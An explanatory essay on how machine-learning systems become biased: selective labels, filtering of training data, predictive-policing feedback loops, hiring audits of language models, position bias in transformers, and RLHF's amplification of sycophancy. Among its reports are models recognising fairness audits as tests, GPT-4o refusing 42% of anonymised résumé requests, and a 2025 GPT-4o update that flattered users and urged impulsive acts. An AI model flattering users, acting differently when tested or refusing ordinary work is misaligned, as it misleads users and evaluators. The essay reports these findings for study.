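A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 100 who seem most reliable, of whom 95 repay. Of the 900 the officer turns down, 630 would have repaid. The true repayment rate for self-employed applicants is 72.5%, but the lender's records show 95%. A model trained on these records, without any data from the interviews, will rate self-employed applicants as very likely to repay. If the lender then lets the model approve all of them, more than a quarter of the loans will fail.

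Selective labels can also hurt applicants. If a lender has always refused people from one neighbourhood, it has no records of whether they repay loans, so a model that initially rates them as poor risks will have no data to correct that rating.

Collecting more records of approved loans would make the 95% more precise but would not move it towards 72.5%. The lender could estimate the true figure by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though in this example 30% of those applicants would default. Courts have the same gap in their data but can hardly release prisoners at random to fill it. They know whether people reoffend only if those people have been released, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

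### Whose writing passes the filter

Much of the text that large language models learn from comes from the web. Developers filter this text because a lot of it is spam or gibberish. One method uses resemblance to a reference collection, such as encyclopedia articles and books, as a proxy for quality. Developers train a classifier to distinguish the collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages most like the collection. The classifier can detect vocabulary, spelling, subject and formality, but it cannot directly check whether a page is true or useful. It may keep a polished but misleading press release and reject a careful account of a local flood because the writer used dialect.

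Suppose 90% of the useful pages are in standard English and 10% are in a dialect, and a filter keeps 60% of the standard English pages and 20% of the dialect pages. The dialect's share of the training text falls from 10% to 3.6%. The usual training objective is an average over all the text, so learning to predict the dialect well now improves it less.

Filters for abusive language can have a similar effect. A developer who cleaned training data with the toxicity classifier described earlier would discard more than half of the harmless comments that mention Black people, and the model would learn about Black people from what was left. Without the filter, however, the model would also learn from the abuse. A developer can at least measure how much harmless text about each group and in each dialect a filter removes.

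### When a system's decisions become its data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The crimes those patrols discover then go into the records the software uses next. Ensign and colleagues studied this loop in a simple model with two districts and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, that district's count goes up by one. The other district's count stays the same, even if crimes occurred there.

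Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but the records start with three crimes in district A and one in district B. The next recorded crime has a 3/4 chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 4/5, and a 1/4 chance of being in B, which would lower A's share to 3/5. On average A's share will be

3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4

which is where it started. The same is true at every later step, so nothing pulls the share towards the correct value of one half. It wanders at first, then settles as each new crime becomes a smaller part of the total.

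Each district's final share of patrols is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If each district starts with one crime, every split of the patrols is equally likely in the long run, including very lopsided ones. Larger starting counts make the outcome less random. In the study's data, the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would still end up with about 62% of the patrols, because the model would preserve the old imbalance almost exactly. Choosing between the districts by a fair coin toss would eventually show that the rates were equal.

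Small differences in crime make the loop worse. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% to A and 52% to B. But because each visit to B is slightly more likely to find a crime, B's share of new records is higher than its share of old ones. B's share of visits therefore keeps growing, and in the long run it gets all of them.

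Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as crimes the officer discovers, the model's formula gives district A about 46% of the patrols, close to the 48% it should get. The gap grows as the districts' crime rates move apart or as the software relies more on discoveries.

The team also simulated policing in Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. When their model learned only from crimes that patrols discovered, it sent every patrol to the one of two districts with more drug use, although that district warranted only 56.7% of them. Results from PredPol, a commercial program then used by the Los Angeles police, varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share. The simulations show how the software can behave under the study's assumptions,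 but they don't establish what happened in any city.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the software's inputs without changing the software itself. Each time an officer discovers a crime, the system discards the record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, the system keeps a tenth of A's discoveries and nine-tenths of B's. With equal crime rates, both districts then add to the records at the same rate (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), but the system discards 82% of the crimes that officers discover. Reported crimes do not need this correction. In the simulations, it brought both the simple model and PredPol close to the true split, though PredPol remained noisy.

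The correction relies on the strong assumptions that patrols don't affect crime rates and that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If officers recorded twice as many offences per visit in A as in B for the same amount of crime, the corrected system would estimate twice as much crime in A.

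### What hiring models associate with groups

A model trained on hiring data can also repeat past decisions. Amazon developed a tool to assess job applicants and later abandoned it. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool had learned from past hiring in male-dominated technical jobs and marked down résumés that contained the word "women". The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes such tools as another runaway feedback loop. The loop forms only if the employer hires the people the tool prefers and then uses them as training examples for the next version.

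Employers can now use general language models to assess résumés. Even if a model wasn't trained on the employer's past decisions, it may have learned associations between jobs and demographic groups from its training text. Researchers test for these associations by changing a detail that suggests a candidate's group while keeping the qualifications the same.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. The models tended to favour résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men and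 to give low ranks to those with details typical of Malay and Indian women. In direct comparisons with the original résumé, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's.

Some details might be relevant to the job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, could suggest technical skill. But in a follow-up with four models, the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and none of the jobs required a particular language. The version that suggested a Chinese candidate still won most often. Tan and colleagues used synthetic résumés with deliberately stereotyped details, and they warn that the results measure how susceptible the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

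Other audits find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese résumés under men's and women's names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name. The effect was clear in four models but not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Removing the name nearly eliminated the effect, though GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests.

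In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that names had little or no effect in most of their tests. When four models scored résumés for 14 jobs in India, surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference overall. With names typical of US ethnic groups, Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences and the other three models showed none. Roy and colleagues caution that a lack of significant differences does not prove a model is neutral.

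The same four models did associate jobs with groups when asked to invent names for people in various occupations. They almost never gave an orthopaedic surgeon a woman's name, and surnames from the disadvantaged castes and tribes made up 8% to 11% of their answers, though these groups make up about 29% of India's population. So an association can be strong when a model invents a person and have no detectable average effect when it scores a detailed résumé. Averages can hide large individual differences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Differences between other pairs of names went the opposite way, which suggests scattered errors more than a consistent bias, but such errors can still harm individual candidates.

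### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly because they vary different things and test different models. A name is a weaker signal of ethnicity than a list of languages, and a model may also treat languages as a qualification. Iso and colleagues found gender effects in about 60% of occupations with the first Llama model but little or none with later ones, although the candidate's college still had an effect in some newer models.

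Even audits of the same model can disagree. Iso and colleagues found no clear gender bias in GPT-4o, whereas Hoffstedde and colleagues found their largest effect in that model. Iso and colleagues used English résumés and a statistical method that sets weak effects to exactly zero, which could hide an average difference of a sixth of a point. Hoffstedde and colleagues used Japanese résumés and a method that can detect small but consistent differences.

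Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains the conflict. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, which rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant. Without a correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. In hiring, Black candidates' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Being listed first moved a candidate about as much as any group difference did.

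These results limit how large any bias could be, but they don't show that there is none. In hiring, the data rule out a ranking penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places. The limits for lending and triage are looser, at 0.13 and 0.23 places, so a larger penalty could have gone undetected there.

Models can also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and in 89% of cases later described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. Real applicants never have identical résumés, so such an audit may be a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test.

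Faulty comparisons can show a bias that isn't there. In one of the researchers' own checks, new wording seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

A small average effect can still matter when an employer interviews only the top scorers, because a difference of one point can decide who gets an interview. In the Singapore study, all 41 versions of a résumé had the same qualifications and should have tied for first place, but the average group's version got the top score for only about 30% of jobs.

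### What better data can fix

The pneumonia study gives some support to the common view that models are biased only because their data are. Balancing the two hospitals' pneumonia rates cut the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals from 0.258 to 0.007, without any change to the architecture or objective. Likewise, the lender could correct its records by making loans to a random selection of the applicants it would normally reject.

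More varied data may help even when a shortcut remains. In Indiana, the network trained on scans from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the network trained only on NIH scans and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai's. There were so few cases of pneumonia that these differences could be due to chance. But the combined network may well have been the best choice for Indiana. If so, the main danger was that a hospital would place too much trust in its AUC of 0.931 on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

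Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many scans that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then score well across hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not been treated yet. Adding scans taken before treatment would solve this. More scans from other hospitals would not help if they also came from patients who already had tubes.

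This can fairly be called a data problem, and so can underspecification, since records of patients with low blood pressure who came by car would show which triage model was right. But a developer would have to suspect that a model relies on arrival by ambulance before knowing to look for those patients, and real data contain far more coincidences than anyone can list. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly for the behaviour a model needs and developing training methods that favour sound rules.

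Accurate and complete records would not have fixed the care-management tool, because the error was choosing to predict cost. Calling this a data problem because the target is a column in the dataset would stretch the term to cover nearly everything, and a hospital could no longer use it to decide whether to collect more records or predict something else.

The preference for women is also hard to explain by historical data alone. A model that reproduced past hiring would probably favour men, as Amazon's tool did. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention the proposal that a later stage of training, which uses human feedback, overcorrects for the male bias in the original text. If so, the preference comes at least partly from how developers adjust the model after it has learned from the text. Their audit did not test this, but a developer could by running the same résumés through a model before and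 after that stage.

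## How does the architecture favour some answers over others?

Even when a hospital trains a network on representative data with the right target, more than one rule can fit its records. Whether the network learns a good one depends on its inductive bias, which comes partly from the architecture and partly from the training procedure. In language models, the architecture also makes the weight of a piece of information depend on its position in the text, so an employer who asks a model to compare two résumés may get a different answer after swapping their order.

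### A preference for simple rules

Researchers call neural networks' tendency towards simple rules *simplicity bias* and measure it in several ways. Some compress a list of a network's answers and see how short it becomes, while others check how close the boundary between its classes is to a straight line. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequency, meaning how sharply a network's output varies as its input changes.

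The untrained language models mentioned earlier favoured simple sequences, and a tiny network shows how this can happen. It has two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0. It multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds a constant of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, and answers yes if the total is above zero. This gives 16 possible settings, and there are also 16 possible rules for turning two such inputs into a yes or a no. Eight of the settings produce a constant answer (always yes or always no), whereas only two would if each rule had one setting. The other eight settings each produce a different rule, and no setting produces the remaining six rules, which include "yes if exactly one input is yes". A network with random settings is therefore more likely to follow a constant rule than it would be if all 16 rules were equally likely. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a similar bias towards simple rules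 in deep networks.

*SimBa* (2024) attributes some of this tilt to particular components, such as layers that rescale the numbers passing through the network. It also describes the older explanation, that the tilt comes from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure. This method adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise steers the network towards solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. These solutions tend to be simpler.

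Networks also learn simple rules first. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), they begin by giving every input the same answer, which matches the overall outcomes. If 5% of patients need critical care, a triage network would start by giving every patient a risk of about 5%. Kalimeris and colleagues found that the next improvements closely resemble those of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, and that networks learn more complex rules later.

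This order of learning often helps, because a simple rule is less likely to fit accidents in the data. But the simplest feature may not be the most reliable. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which either of two features could predict the class. One feature needed a single cut-off, while the other needed more because its values fell into three bands that alternated between the classes. The networks relied more on the feature with one cut-off, even when the other separated the classes by a wider margin and so left more room for measurement error.

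Predicting urgency from heart rate at triage takes two cut-offs, since both very low and very high values are dangerous, while arrival by ambulance needs only one. If both features predict urgency in a hospital's records, simplicity bias favours the shortcut, arrival by ambulance.

### How a transformer combines words

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list using the lists of other tokens.

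For every token, the layer computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j that i can read, which gives a score z(i, j). It then turns the scores into weights:

weight of j = exp(z(i, j)) / sum of exp(z(i, k)) over every token k that i can read

The weights are all above zero and add up to 1. Attention uses them to average the tokens' values. Three other parts of the design affect which tokens count most:

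- A *causal mask* lets each token read only itself and earlier tokens. The model learns by predicting the next token, and without the mask it could simply look at the answer.
- A *residual connection* adds the result of attention to the token's existing numbers instead of replacing them, so the token keeps some of its own content.
- A *positional encoding* tells the model about order. One method, ALiBi, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Another, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score reflects how far apart the tokens are.

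### Why masking favours the beginning

Suppose a text has three tokens, each token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it, and the model has no residual connections or positional encodings. After one layer, the first token's representation contains only the first token, the second's is an equal mix of the first two, and the third's is an equal mix of all three.

In the second layer the third token again takes a third from each position, but it is now averaging mixtures. Its weight on the first input is

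1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

After two layers, the third token's weight on the second input is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18, and its weight on the third is 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18. The first token gains weight because it reaches the third both directly and through the second. After a third layer, the first token has 79% of the weight.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift does not depend on equal weights. If a network has only causal attention and its parameters stay within bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text, and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. The proof relies on attention weights never reaching exactly zero, which means that every token draws some information from the first token at every layer.

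Positional encodings work against this drift. Wu and colleagues found that with an ALiBi-style penalty of strength m per token of distance, influence peaks roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back after t layers. Adding layers moves the peak towards the beginning of the input. At m = 0.1, it is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end, so doubling m to 0.2 brings the 10-layer peak to about 45 tokens back.

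The team then trained small attention networks on a matching task. Each input listed eight labelled items and then a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The match was equally likely to be in any position during training, but the networks still did better when it came early, and this advantage was larger in deeper networks. Both kinds of positional encoding reduced the advantage, the ALiBi-style penalty more than RoPE.

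This result counts against the argument in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) that transformers have no sense of order apart from positional encodings, so any preference for early tokens must come from the data or the task. The argument leaves out the causal mask, which by itself treats positions unequally.

### What pulls weight back to the end

Residual connections are one reason real language models do not ignore every token after the first. Suppose each token in the three-token example keeps half of its own content at every layer and takes the other half from attention. The table gives the third token's weights on the first, second and third inputs.

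| Layers | Attention only | With half kept at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

After two or three layers, the residual version is U-shaped, with the least weight on the middle. This resembles the "lost in the middle" problem in real models, where a model finds information more reliably at the start or end of a long text than in between. By ten layers, most of the weight has moved to the first token anyway.

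Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let the balance between carried-over content and attention vary from layer to layer. Under assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues, they proved that the first token comes to dominate as layers are added if the layers' attention shares add up to infinity, as they do when every share is one half. If the shares shrink fast enough to have a finite total, later tokens keep some influence however many layers there are. In networks of realistic depth, masking shifts influence towards the beginning, while residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. In the models studied, the combined effect was often U-shaped, with influence strongest at the beginning and end.

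The team compared these predictions with the measured influence of each token on the model's next word in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The main test covered ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The team measured error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a share of the text's length. Predictions from attention alone had an average error of 0.62, and those from a fixed half-and-half mixture had an average error of 0.60. Using each layer's measured mixture reduced the error to 0.09. The theory also correctly predicted the direction of change in all 24 tests where the team strengthened or weakened attention.

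These are good predictions, but they do not show that architecture alone causes the U-shape. The researchers measured the mixtures in trained models, so training may have shaped those mixtures. For models with RoPE, the calculation also used attention patterns from trained models. A token's influence on the next word is also different from the model's accuracy at finding information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two for later work.

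Untrained models provide better evidence that the architecture contributes to the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in the language models Qwen2 and GPT-2 before any training, with and without RoPE. Standard training did not remove it, but Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome.

### What training adds

Mihai's popular article *The Problem with AI Discrimination* describes position bias as part of a model's mathematical structure, "independent of the data it sees". The untrained models support part of this, but training data also matter. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the correct item was always first or last. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour only the first position. Networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends, and those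 that also had a mask did worst in the middle. The U-shape did not appear when the training data favoured no position or had the other patterns of bias that the team tried, so in these networks it depended on both the data and the architecture.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) similarly links the preference for recent information to training tasks that mostly require it, and the preference for early information to designs that process text in order. A network that read lists one item at a time recalled the first items almost perfectly, while T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to start its recall from any item. The networks differ in more than reading direction, so the comparison can't isolate the mask's effect.

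### When the order of résumés decides

The order in which candidates are presented might matter even when the documents are short and one candidate is better. Roy and colleagues, whose tests of names mostly found no effect, also tested whether language models could recognise the better of two candidates. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé with all the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three of these or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgements, so the stronger candidate was usually but not always obvious.

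Four models judged the résumés in six formats: a pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. In the two-candidate format, all four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues report the difference as "58% more" for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. When the stronger résumé came first, both models chose it less than half the time.

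Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, which may overstate the result, since the format also allowed a tie. But a good candidate who ties instead of winning because of the order of two files still has reason to complain. In the rankings of four, the strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall. Its chances were best when it was listed last and fell as it moved towards the top.

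Other studies have found the opposite preference. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models made 30,690 choices between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, and most favoured the candidate listed first. The models chose that candidate 63.5% of the time overall, according to *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*, a Kickresume newsletter for job seekers. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 preferred the first option under all ten wordings tested, but the preference was about five times as strong under one wording as under another.

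The same model can favour the first option in some comparisons and a later one in others. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose between résumés or between paint colours for a child's room, with options of similar quality in each comparison. All three tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. With three options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one. In one group of colours, Llama 3 8B chose the first half the time and the last half the time, and never chose the middle one.

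The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's choice more than their gender does. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its preferred position 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when one was a man and the other a woman. Order effects can also create disparities between groups. For instance, if software lists applicants alphabetically, people from an ethnic group whose surnames often begin with letters late in the alphabet will tend to be listed last.

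The same problem affects developers who use one language model to judge other models' answers. If the judge favours whichever answer comes second and the developer always puts the new model's answer there, the new model will look better than the old one even if their answers are equally good.

### Why masking does not settle the direction

Masking gives early tokens more influence, so by itself it would seem to favour the first résumé. It can't explain why the four models in the hiring audit favoured the second, or why the position that models favoured in the colour test depended on the quality of the options. Several other explanations are possible.

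Instructions and a job description usually come before the first résumé, which puts it nearer the middle of the prompt, while the second résumé is close to the point where the model gives its answer. A U-shaped profile would then favour the second résumé. An employer could easily test this by moving the job description to the end. But this explanation cannot be complete, because many models prefer the first candidate.

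A model that gives more weight to the first résumé does not necessarily favour it, because the model might react more strongly to its faults as well as its merits. That would fit the results of Yin and colleagues, where the first option gained if both were good and lost if both were poor. It fits the hiring audit less well, because candidates with extra qualifications also did best in last place, although more weight on their merits should have helped them in first place.

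Training could account for the rest. Models are trained on different text and human judgements, and may learn particular ways of answering certain kinds of question. The studies also used different models, prompts and résumés, so their results don't establish how much each factor contributes. The studies do show that employers can't infer which position a model favours from its causal mask, and have to test the prompt they will use.

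Order effects may be shrinking in some settings. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that they become rarer as models get larger, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the first option had an advantage of only 2.1 percentage points in its screening questions. But the 2026 study also found effects of up to 23.3 points in GPT-5-mini when the model was asked for a yes or no. The hiring audit also used large recent models, and order still changed their choices.

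### Ties and real preferences

The harm caused by the order of the options depends on what the model would otherwise have chosen. *Utility Engineering* argues that models use position to express indifference. A model that has to choose and always says "A", whichever option is labelled A, may have no preference. Treating such cases as ties made the researchers' predictions of the model's other choices markedly more accurate.

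Yin and colleagues showed that order can also override a real preference. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, the models chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours, which looks like indifference between the colours. At temperature 1, the models showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour pair. In one comparison of résumés, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

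In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0 it always picks the first option, because the 0.2 bonus is larger than its 0.1 preference for B, so running both orders gives one win each. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value reveals the preference. B then wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% on average.

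### What reduces order effects

The simplest remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the model picks the same candidate twice. This doubles the number of requests, but it prevents either candidate from winning on position alone. If the model's choice changes with the order, the result is a tie. That is unfair to the stronger candidate when there is one, which is one reason Yin and colleagues say that averaging over orders is not a reliable cure.

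They recommend asking many times at a higher temperature. In the example above, about 70 requests, split between the two orders, would typically be enough to distinguish a 62.5% win rate from an even split. That is manageable for two finalists, but comparing a whole pool of applicants this way would take far more requests.

Researchers can make fewer requests by varying the order across comparisons instead of repeating each one, as *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) does. Position effects then cancel out in the study's averages. An employer who used this method would spread the advantage of a favoured place in the order more evenly among applicants, but each applicant would still be judged in only one place.

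Scoring each résumé separately prevents the order of candidates from affecting the scores. It also takes only 100 requests for 100 applicants, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score out of 100 in all 14 jobs for three models and in 13 jobs for the fourth. Smaller differences were harder to detect. Removing one required qualification lowered the average score in 11 to 14 jobs, depending on the model.

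The same models' treatment of missing qualifications also depended on whether they gave a score or only a pass or fail. With only a pass or fail, Nemotron-3-Ultra's decisions became stricter in just 2 of the 14 jobs after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 passed every version of the résumé, even though its average score fell from 72 to 59.5 without the three qualifications. Scores out of 100 avoid much of this problem, but they have no natural pass mark. The cut-off that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer who changes models has to set the threshold again.

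Some methods use position bias instead of removing it. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many systems find the right candidate more easily near the top of a list. It uses a simple word comparison to move likely matches there before the language model sees them. If that first step ranks someone wrongly, the position bias adds to the error. With models that favour the last résumé, like the four in the hiring audit, this order would put the likely matches at a disadvantage.

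Changing attention would address the cause in the architecture, for example by letting each token read only a short window of nearby earlier tokens. In the three-token example without residual connections, if each token can read only itself and the one before it, the first token has 50% of the weight after three layers instead of 79%. Wu and colleagues proved that a narrower window slows the drift towards the first token but cannot stop it. A narrower window also means that information from distant tokens needs more layers to arrive.

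Another option is to use a formula for attention weights that can give a token a weight of exactly zero, which breaks some of the paths back to the beginning. In earlier experiments cited by Wu and colleagues, this reduced the excess attention on first tokens. None of these studies measured whether either change makes hiring decisions less dependent on order. An employer who rents access to a finished model cannot make such changes, and a developer would normally have to retrain the model.

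## Why does training on human approval distort a model's answers?

People ask language models for facts, advice and opinions, and no formula measures whether the answers are good. Developers therefore use human approval as a proxy. They ask raters which answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. But people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them or sounds confident, and training can turn a mild preference for such answers into a strong tendency in the model to give them.

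### From predicting text to earning approval

A language model first learns by next-token prediction. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but may not answer questions well.

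Developers then adjust the base model in a stage called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model on ideal answers, has it answer further prompts, scores those answers with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

When the scores come from human judgements, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can't judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices using the formula

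probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. If raters prefer A 62% of the time, A's score should be about 0.5 higher than B's.

The language model then trains to raise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they are the same. This penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The smaller β is, the harder training pushes for reward.

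### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The objective has an exact optimum. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why models agree with users who are wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.

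Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. The two kinds of answer earn the same reward except for a bonus of 0.5 for agreeing. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The new odds are about 37, so the model now agrees about 97% of the time.

The formula comes from balancing the reward against the penalty. If training raises the probability of agreement by a tiny amount, the average reward rises by 0.5 times that amount, and the penalty rises by β × ln(new odds/old odds) times that amount. Training should stop when these two increases are equal, which happens when new odds/old odds = exp(0.5/β).

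The reward model would learn a bonus of 0.5 for the agreeing answer from raters who prefer it 62% of the time. The trained model favors that answer more strongly than the raters do. With β = 1, however, the same bonus would raise agreement only from 20% to 29%.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the false belief only once in 100,000 answers, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise agreement to about 0.15%. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief at the start is therefore much harder to train to agree with it. Real training only approximates the optimum, and Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how any particular product will behave.

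### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this result along with an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that sycophancy tends to increase with model size.

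Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but a developer could do so by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

Researchers tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

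The reward models therefore scored truthful answers higher on most prompts, but training on their scores can still increase sycophancy overall. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward model gives a bonus of 0.5 to agreement on 35% of prompts and to correction on the rest. At β = 0.1, agreement rises to 97% on the first group and falls to almost zero on the second. The overall rate rises from 20% to 34% because agreement could rise by up to 80 percentage points on any prompt but fall by only 20.

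Shapira and colleagues also checked whether these scores predict the effect of optimisation. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. These results are good evidence that the reward affects how sycophantic a model becomes. However, the scores were measured on agreeing and correcting answers that the researchers had instructed a model to write, and these may differ from the answers a model gives without such instructions.

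### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

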